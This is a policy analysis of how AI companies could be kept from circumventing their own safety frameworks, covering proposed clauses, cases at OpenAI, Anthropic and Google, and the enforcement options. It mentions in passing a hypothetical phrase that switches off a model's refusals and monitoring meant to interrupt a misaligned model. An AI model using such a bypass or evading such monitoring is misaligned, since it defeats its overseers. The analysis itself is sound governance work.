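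Competition can also raise standards. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic promises that if all its competitors with highly capable models can make a strong safety case, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and will delay development until it does. If one competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay development. These promises depend on "strong evidence" about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether the promises apply.

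No clause can stop a company from lowering its safeguards for competitive reasons and claiming other reasons. The general clause would still apply to the reduction, because it covers reductions made for any reason.

### Weaker and stronger versions

A company that finds the set too demanding could adopt the weaker wording for some clauses, and one that wants to leave itself less discretion could use the stronger versions.

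| Clause | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One general aim in the introduction | Each commitment also gives an example of conduct that would defeat it |
| General clause | Applies only if avoiding a safeguard was the sole purpose | Applies if avoiding a safeguard was any effect, however minor |
| Aggregation | Covers only models from the same pre-training run | Also covers combinations that customers could build with public tools |
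| Evaluation | Fixes the pass marks but not the tests | An outside body keeps the record and chooses some of the tests |
| Deployment | Covers only use outside the company | Begins with the first training run in which the model uses tools |
| Interpretation | The stricter reading applies only to models already rated dangerous | Any reading that an outsider submits applies unless the company publishes a rebuttal before release |
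| Amendment | 30 days' notice, with no special rule for models near a threshold | No relaxation applies to any model already in training |
| Competitors | OpenAI's three existing conditions | A competitor's conduct can only raise safeguards |

The weaker general clause would achieve very little, since a company can nearly always name a second purpose. The weaker aggregation clause is better. It would miss student models and combinations, but it is easy to apply and would stop a company from restarting the count with each update. The stronger general clause would probably do more harm than good, because almost every engineering decision slightly affects some test.

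### GPT-5.3-Codex

The interpretation clause would have settled this case. OpenAI called its own wording ambiguous, and under the clause that admission is enough to make the stricter reading apply. The clarification OpenAI published with the model would have come too late because pre-training had already begun, and probably too late for GPT-5.4 Thinking as well.

The evaluation clause leads to the same result even on OpenAI's reading. Without a robust test for long-range autonomy, OpenAI would have had to treat the ability as present.

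Before large-scale internal use, OpenAI would therefore have needed both a Safeguards Report on misalignment and monitoring that could stop harm in progress, or it could have kept internal use small until the monitoring was ready.

People could still have disputed what "large-scale" means, since OpenAI's framework gives no number of users or tasks. The clause would also give the next company a reason not to admit that its wording is ambiguous. That would be unfortunate, because OpenAI's openness allowed outsiders to examine the decision.

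### GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Under the deployment clause, OpenAI deployed GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025, when software developers could use it, and owed a report that day. Its statement that the model was "not a frontier model" would not have changed this. (It published its current framework a day later, so the case can only show how the clauses would work.)

The report could have been short. METR's sample text allows a lighter process for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. The evaluation clause allows something similar, because a good comparison can rule out a capability. If OpenAI had compared the new model with o3, which it had not yet released, it would have had to publish enough about o3 for readers to check the comparison. It could have used an older model instead. How much evidence such a comparison needs would still be debatable.

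Gemini 2.5 Pro is the easiest of the five cases, because nobody could describe all the free users of Google's app as testers. The report would have been due at release, about three weeks before Google published one. Google said it had already tested the model, so the clause would mainly have required it to write up the results sooner.

None of the clauses sets a minimum for what a report must cover, so they would not have addressed the critics' other complaint, that the document contained too little. A company could meet the deadline with two vague pages. The simplest fix would be to define "report" as a document that gives the recorded tests, their pass marks and the model's results.

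### Anthropic's version 2.2

Version 2.2 excluded more insiders from the threats that Anthropic's security standard covers. The amendment clause would have kept the earlier, stricter text in force until June 13, 2025, three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The ban on relaxing duties near a threshold would have kept that text in force for Claude Opus 4 after that date, because Anthropic could not rule out that the model needed the higher level of protection.

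For a narrower standard to apply to this model, Anthropic would have had to adopt it before the model came within six months of the threshold. Version 2.0, from October 2024, was probably the last revision early enough.

The interpretation clause treats a clarification that relaxes a duty much like a change that does so. It would therefore not have helped Anthropic to reply that version 2.2 only clarified what the standard had always meant, on the grounds that the earlier text did not list every insider it left out.

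Anthropic gave no reason for the change in its short summary, but it gave a better argument on the substance in the policy's changelog. The biological threat that the standard addressed involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to the risk. Its threshold for automated research involved sabotage by the model itself, so theft hardly mattered there.

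If that is right, the amendment clause would have delayed a model over a safeguard with little value. But one employee who stole the weights and posted them online could also give many people an unguarded model. With 30 days' notice, outsiders could have raised this point before the change took effect. The clause would have produced a clear answer for Claude Opus 4, but it is disputable whether that answer would have been worth the delay.

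### Astra

The evaluation clause would have treated Astra as Critical from August 7, 2026, when OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that rating. The duty to halt development would therefore have applied more than three weeks before OpenAI confirmed the rating.

OpenAI had not published its standard for Critical safeguards, so the amendment clause would have kept the duty to halt development in full force until 30 days after publication. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework uses the word "halt", so slowing down would not have met the clause.

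The date on which the halt could have ended depends on what counts as the standard:

| What counts as publishing the standard | When the 30 days would have ended |
|---|---|
| The list of controls in the August 7 announcement | September 6, 2026 |
| The fuller description of August 18 | September 17, 2026 |
| A revised framework with a Critical standard | Still running in early December, if OpenAI has published none |

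Even on the reading most favourable to OpenAI, it restarted the large training run on August 28 and released Astra on September 3 too early. It could have avoided the halt by publishing the standard at least a month before a model reached the threshold, as it had said it expected to do.

People could still have disputed what "development" meant. Testing the model and securing its environment are arguably not development, and halting them would have been absurd. When OpenAI moved its paused work to more secure systems, it gave priority to work on safety and alignment. Fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests is harder to classify, because it protects people but also brings the product closer to launch. A framework that uses the word "halt" should list the work that may continue.

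### Two innocent cases

OpenAI tested Astra on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor.

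The evaluation clause would have allowed this, since OpenAI added a test. But it would have stopped OpenAI from retiring ExploitBench. Every new model gets full marks on that test, so any harder replacement would be less likely to reveal a capability. The company would have had to keep a useless test and treat every later model as dangerous. Anthropic had a similar problem with its quick biology tests.

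The second innocent case is an urgent fix. Suppose a company discovers that a certain phrase switches off its model's refusals, and it can close the gap the same day with a little extra training. The patched model is a new version, so the deployment clause requires the company to finish its evaluations before releasing it. If these take two weeks, the clause leaves the public exposed to the flaw for two weeks.

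Both cases need an exception:

> *Exceptions.* The Company may retire a test if a model that other evidence has shown to be below the threshold also reaches the pass mark, and if the Company decides to retire the test before it tests the next model. It may deploy a change before finishing its evaluations if the change only closes a vulnerability, a quick run of its automated tests shows no gain in dangerous capability, and waiting would leave people exposed to harm. It will disclose its use of either exception within seven days and finish any postponed evaluation within 30 days.

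The exception for tests requires evidence of a false alarm. A company relying on it would have to name an older model that reached the pass mark and explain how it knows the older model is not dangerous. The hypothetical company that swapped in harder hacking tasks a week before a launch could not do this if no earlier model had reached the mark.

The exception for fixes is narrow because carmakers in Europe stretched a similar one until it covered ordinary wear on the engine. A company might bundle a capability upgrade with a security patch, so the exception covers only changes that do nothing except close the vulnerability. Extra training can still have side effects, which the quick tests are meant to find. METR's sample text already calls for light, possibly automated evaluations after each stage of later training, so a company that followed it would have such tests ready.

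The fix might not involve the model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI removed vulnerable shared services and reduced its systems' default access. The eight clauses would not have delayed that work, because it changed the environment and weakened no safeguard. A company that tightens its framework in an emergency does not need the exception either, since the stricter text applies at once. The company could withhold details of a flaw from its published reasons until it had fixed the flaw.

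A company could still abuse the exception by calling every release a fix. Disclosure within seven days would at least let outsiders count how often it used the exception.

### When nobody can prove intent

All of these clauses apply regardless of the company's intent. The alternative is a purpose test, under which a clause applies only if the company acted in order to avoid a safeguard. Such a test is fairer to companies, because they don't have to undo decisions made for good reasons. It also matches what most people mean by evasion.

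But outsiders rarely have the emails. They could infer purpose from timing, as tax judges do, and the eight days between version 2.2 and Claude Opus 4 would support such an inference. Anthropic's published reasons would count against it, and without internal records outsiders would have no good way to tell which explanation is right. The public documents on GPT-5.3-Codex are just as inconclusive.

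Anthropic's policy contains a small purpose test, which says the company will "strive to avoid" making its roadmap goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". An outsider who sees a weaker goal cannot tell whether Anthropic failed to meet the old one or learned that it was misguided. A test based on effects would be much easier to check. For example, whenever Anthropic adopted a weaker goal, it could grade itself on the old one for one more period.

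Effect tests have two weaknesses. They depend on a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, which the company may dispute, and they also cover innocent conduct. To illustrate how much the exceptions matter, suppose a company makes 100 changes a year to its models and tests, 10 of them evasive.

| Test | Evasive changes caught, out of 10 | Innocent changes caught, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
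| Purpose test | 3 | 1 |
| Effect test without exceptions | 9 | 20 |
| Effect test with exceptions | 8 | 5 |

Without exceptions, the effect test catches 6 more evasive changes than the purpose test, but it also needlessly delays 19 more innocent ones. With the exceptions, it catches 5 more evasive changes and delays only 4 more innocent ones. The exceptions therefore prevent 15 needless delays and let one more evasion through, which is worthwhile unless that evasion would be catastrophic. For the most dangerous thresholds, such as OpenAI's Critical level, a company might reasonably omit the exception for retiring tests.

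The choice also depends on the consequence of failing the test. If the company only has to run the evaluation after all, a mistaken finding wastes some time and money, and an effect test is fair. But a company should not face a public finding of bad faith or a large penalty for avoiding a safeguard by accident. A framework could use effects to decide whether the safeguard is due, and consider purpose only when somebody proposes to punish the company for avoiding it.

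## Who interprets the clauses and what follows from a breach

Someone has to decide how the eight clauses apply, such as whether a main effect of some step was to delay a safeguard, or whether the risk is really no higher as a result. The invented company described earlier, which shipped a much stronger system as an update and skipped a six-week evaluation, might run a quick test, find that the new system scores no higher than the old one, and argue that the general clause does not apply. A manager responsible for the launch has an incentive to accept that argument. An outsider applying the same clause might ask how the system scores with tools and more time to reason.

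An interpreter has to be independent of the launch, see the company's evidence and have the power to delay a release. Few existing arrangements meet all three requirements.

### Interpreters inside the company

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the company's policy, proposes changes to it, approves deployments and receives reports that staff have broken the rules. The officer has excellent access and can hold back a model, but will often review their own earlier decisions.

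Anthropic reduces this problem by letting staff report anonymously, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer. If a report concerns the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. But the channel is for "potential noncompliance", and a company that circumvents its policy still complies with the wording. An anti-circumvention clause would let staff report conduct that defeats the purpose of a promise, even if nobody outside the company ever enforced the clause.

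OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group interpret the clauses. The group can only recommend safeguards, and it also takes part in the judgments that outsiders later dispute. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, an OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the group was among the experts who had confirmed that the model lacked long-range autonomy, so it could hardly have reviewed that finding independently.

Employees may also see a problem but be unable to get it fixed. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about model cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face breach, but without effect.

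A board committee can overrule management, and its members have less at stake in any one launch, but it usually learns about launches from management. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer approve each Risk Report before the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive it. Directors who hear about the disguised update a month later can criticise it, but customers are already using it by then. A committee would do better with its own technical employee who sees release plans early.

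### Reviewers from outside

Anthropic has begun working toward public outside review of its Risk Reports, which it describes as an experiment. Reviewers must have experience evaluating dangerous capabilities, no financial interest in Anthropic, and no close personal relationship with anyone there. The Trust must approve them. They see the report with almost nothing removed. They have to protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about the company's conduct.

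The company has more control over when such a review takes place. Unless the Trust asks for a review, Anthropic must arrange one only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that the public could not judge its conclusions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, so the company can avoid this requirement by concluding that it has not. The condition about missing information is better designed, because the officer, the chief executive, the board and the Trust can each decide that a report meets it.

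The external review also comes late. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board does and have 30 days to comment, so their views may arrive 37 days after the board sees it. The report mostly covers models that the public can already use. Anthropic hopes to complete external reviews before the board's own review but has set no date for this change. It also does not promise to follow the reviewers' advice.

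About once a year, Anthropic also pays a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could catch a missed deadline, but it would usually miss circumvention, because a company that circumvents a promise has usually followed the procedure.

Outside evaluators embedded in the company, as Amodei has proposed, would see more and see it sooner. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require such evaluators at frontier developers. OpenAI turned to embedded assessments of its own in November 2026. An evaluator working alongside the engineers could notice the disguised update before the company had settled on its name. But people who work at a company every day tend to adopt its assumptions, and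 a company that invites evaluators in voluntarily can ask them to leave.

Outside testers don't usually interpret promises. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations that confirm or add to the evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. A tester can report how well a model hacks without having any say in whether a preview for four hundred customers is a deployment. A company that wants outsiders to answer that kind of question has to ask them explicitly.

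Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that evaluators cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, such as measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to outsiders and a duty to fix the problems found.

Rivals could do some of the testing. Elon Musk has suggested that the leading American companies and several Chinese ones examine each other's models before release. Competitors have the skill to find faults and a reason to look for them, but also a reason to exaggerate them. The leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have instead discussed a standards body, an idea that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modelled on the American brokerage industry's self-regulator. Such a body could gain experience across companies, but its independence would depend on who funded it and who chose its leaders.

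Truly independent reviewers may be scarce because few people know the field. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement SB 53, lists its contributors' current employers. One writer has since joined Anthropic, a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI, and another writer now works for the California office that receives companies' risk summaries. These moves don't suggest that the study was biased, but a rule against any past or future connection with the industry would exclude many of the best reviewers.

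### A government body or an advisory panel

A regulator can demand documents and impose penalties, which no invited reviewer can do. It is independent of the company but not of politics, and it tends to act after the event. It may also have too few technical staff to notice that an update is really a new model.

The UK's tax panel offers a middle course. Before HMRC applies the general anti-abuse rule, it normally has to refer the case to the panel, whose members come from outside the tax authority. Three of them consider whether the arrangement was a reasonable course of action, and they can answer that they don't have enough information to tell. HMRC can apply the rule even if they consider the arrangement reasonable. It publishes the opinions without the taxpayers' names so that advisers can learn from them.

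An AI company could set up something similar without waiting for a law. Before launching an update, it could ask three outsiders whether the update is a new model. They would see the test results and the internal discussion of the release, and would have ten working days to answer. Until they did, the company would treat the system as a new model. The company would keep the final decision, but if it rejected their answer, it would have to publish that answer and its own reasons before the release.

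| Interpreter | Independence from the launch | Access to evidence | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal officer or group | Low | Very good | High for Anthropic's officer, limited for OpenAI's group |
| Board committee | Moderate | Whatever management provides | High, if it learns in time |
| Anthropic's external reviewers | Fairly high | Nearly the full report | None beyond publicity |
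| Embedded evaluators | Depends on who hires and can dismiss them | Potentially very good | Depends on the agreement |
| Government body | High from the company, lower from politics | As much as the law allows | High where a statute provides it |
| Panel on the UK model | Fairly high if its members have fixed terms | Depends on what the company must hand over | Moderate, through delay and publicity |

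The panel looks like the best option a single company could adopt now, especially if an embedded evaluator can refer cases to it. If only the company could refer cases, it would ask only about releases it expected the panel to approve. The tax panel's opinions get some of their force from British judges, whereas a company's own panel would have to rely on publicity alone unless the company's promises had acquired legal force in some other way.

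### How California enforces a company's own text

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework for catastrophic risk, defined roughly as the risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from one incident. If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its own compliance.

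The last duty has an exception for statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. The exception protects only statements. If a court adopted the Midas Project's reading of the GPT-5.3-Codex rule, OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading might excuse its claim that it had complied, but would not excuse the missing safeguards.

Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million for each violation. Even for a developer at the law's revenue minimum of $500 million a year, that is less than one day's revenue. Several violations, the publicity and the disclosure of internal records would probably hurt the developer more than a single fine.

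Because each company writes its own framework, it can reduce its risk of a penalty by making vague promises. Suppose Company A promises that before staff widely use a dangerous model, it will have monitoring that can interrupt the model. Company B promises only "appropriate monitoring". Both then let staff widely use such a model while a team reads the logs the next morning. California can penalize A for breaking its framework, but not B, which can reply that it considered next-day review appropriate.

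Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project told Nolan that the law requires companies only to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it", and that they can change the plan as needed.

A general clause would greatly increase a company's legal exposure under this system. If Company A put the clause in its SB 53 framework, the attorney general could ask a court whether the company had defeated the purpose of a promise. The clause would then have an independent interpreter with real power, but A's lawyers would have a strong reason to leave it out or put it in a separate voluntary document. OpenAI has two frameworks, and if a court enforced only the one written for legal compliance, the stronger promises in the other would be shielded in this way, whether or not OpenAI intended that.

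California could weaken the incentive by requiring more precise frameworks. Ziosi considers how much detail to require one of the main choices the state faces in the law's early years. The attorney general could also argue that "appropriate monitoring" is too vague to count as the description the statute requires. The level of detail California requires will also matter in New York and Illinois, which have adopted similar approaches.

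### European, consumer and securities law

European regulators have stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a systemic risk. It can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

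These powers come from the Act, not the Code of Practice. A company that breaks a commitment in the Code is not automatically liable, but it loses its easiest way of showing that it meets the Act's requirements. The Commission also takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. A company gains less from vague wording in the EU than in California, because its duties under the Act stay the same whatever its framework says. The main gap is that the Act mostly doesn't cover a model used only within a company until the company puts it on the market.

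American consumer law could apply to some of the voluntary commitments. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and the Commission has long used it against companies that broke their published privacy policies. The Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception resembles an anti-circumvention clause because it recognizes that a literally true statement can still be deceptive. If a claim has two meanings for reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the misleading one. OpenAI's argument about ambiguity would be weak under that test.

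The claim must also be likely to affect a consumer's decision. Someone who pays for a chatbot to write emails may not have chosen it for its policy on biological weapons. The Federal Trade Commission must also choose to bring the case. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as bodies that could deal with bad actors in AI, but Duball noted that he left out the commission. States have their own consumer laws, and California's November suit against OpenAI relies partly on one.

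Securities law protects investors, who have a more obvious interest in whether a company might have to halt its main product. In its prospectus for a public share offering, Anthropic warns of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", Duball reports. Buyers can sue over a material misstatement in the registration statement for such an offering without proving intent to deceive. A company could face large claims if it told investors that it halts development at a certain threshold while knowing that it had found a way around the halt.

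Cautious or vague drafting also reduces a company's exposure to investor lawsuits. A company can warn in its prospectus that it may change its framework at any time, and American courts tend to treat general ethical language as aspiration. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive violated the company's ethics code while promoting it, but a federal appeals court held in 2017 that the code made no promise investors could sue on. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that under the main antifraud rule, investors can sue over half-truths but not over pure silence. A company that never mentions its framework to investors is therefore safer from such suits than one that describes it incompletely.

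Liability for actual harm, by contrast, gives a company no reason to weaken the text of its commitments. Duball describes a class action over the Hugging Face breach, in which the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated California's computer-access law. They do not need to show that OpenAI promised anything. But people can bring such claims only after somebody has been hurt.

### The White House accord

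The newest set of promises has almost no legal force. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed a document that the White House called both the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The text fills two pages, including a page of signatures. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it has four points:

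1. Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
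4. An independent board committee oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. In December, the companies agreed on dates. Each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by December 31, Stan reports. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then. They set no date for the auditors' findings.

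The accord works best against companies that relabel a deployment to avoid its controls. Those controls apply during training as well as deployment, so a company gains little by calling a launch a preview or using a model only internally.

The four points are much weaker on evaluations. They name no tests or thresholds, so an auditor who checks whether controls "work" may find only that a company runs easy tests correctly. They also don't explain when several models count as one. Each company writes its own minimum standards, and nothing in the four points would stop it from lowering them later.

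Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls to audit them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the largest risks. The criticism is sound, although Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter qualifications. Anthropic's rules for its external reviewers already cover much of what the accord omits, and the other signatories could copy them.

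Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path to a self-regulatory standard but accepts that it leaves questions open. The accord does commit six rivals to the same basic structure, and they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. An auditor and a board committee could become good interpreters of an anti-circumvention clause, but the companies would first have to adopt one.

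### Would stricter clauses mean fewer promises?

The accord also illustrates the main objection to everything proposed so far, which is that companies may promise less, or withdraw altogether, if they know they cannot escape their promises. Six competitors signed a short, general text that nobody can enforce, but they might not have signed one with a general anti-circumvention clause and an outside panel.

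Suppose a company makes ten promises and evades four when they become expensive, so six hold. If anti-circumvention clauses lead it to make only seven promises and evade one, six still hold. If it makes eight and evades one, seven hold and the clauses help. If it makes five and evades one, only four hold and the clauses do harm. The promises also differ in value. A company is most likely to drop the expensive ones, such as a promise to halt development, and those may matter most.

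Some evidence supports the objection. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause alone once it judged that the promise might become too burdensome to keep. Borrowers resist general clauses in loan contracts. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in July 2025, complaining of legal uncertainty and measures that went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

None of this is conclusive. Anthropic's pause commitment had no anti-circumvention clause and little legal force, so strict drafting cannot explain why the company dropped it. The problem was how much the promise itself required. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the Code despite its legal consequences, though a company that stayed out still had to satisfy the Act by other means. A promise that a company would have evaded is also worth less than it appears. If the company withdraws it openly, governments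 and customers at least know they have to protect themselves in some other way.

One reply is to make the promises mutual, so that a careful company does not lose ground to a careless one. Anthropic has a version of this, in which it promises to match its competitors if they all have strong safeguards. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead in building a highly capable model, it will also delay development until it has a strong argument that the risk is contained. But Anthropic has not promised to delay in what is probably the most likely situation, where a rival with weak safeguards is, say, six months behind. Anthropic might not be far enough ahead to have to delay, and the rival's weak safeguards would release it from the promise to match its competitors.

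Companies could fill the gap with a joint clause, under which each halts if the others do. This would also be an agreement among competitors to hold back a product. In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Even if the suit fails, company lawyers will be nervous about any clause that depends on what a named rival does. Shared definitions and test methods are less risky, because competitors often develop technical standards together. A company could also make a promise, without negotiating it with anyone, that takes effect when a regulator announces a finding.

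It is easier for a company to adopt the clauses in stages. It could begin with the least burdensome ones, such as writing down the purpose of each promise and following the stricter of two readings. Six months later, it could ask a panel for nonbinding opinions, and after a year it could make those opinions binding for its most dangerous threshold. The company could then learn how often the clauses delay harmless work before it takes on the full burden. The text needs to set a date for each stage to start automatically. Otherwise, the later stages may remain missing, like OpenAI's Critical standard.

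Legal minimums answer the objection most directly, because a company cannot escape them by promising less. Legislators could go further and reverse the incentive that SB 53 creates. They could write a strict default, for example that any use outside a sealed test environment counts as deployment, and apply it to every company whose framework lacks a precise definition accepted by a regulator. Company B would then gain nothing from the vague phrase "appropriate monitoring", because the stricter rule would apply instead. Contract scholars call this a penalty default. It would require a legislature to agree on a few definitions and a regulator competent to judge companies' alternatives. Ziosi finds that California still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.
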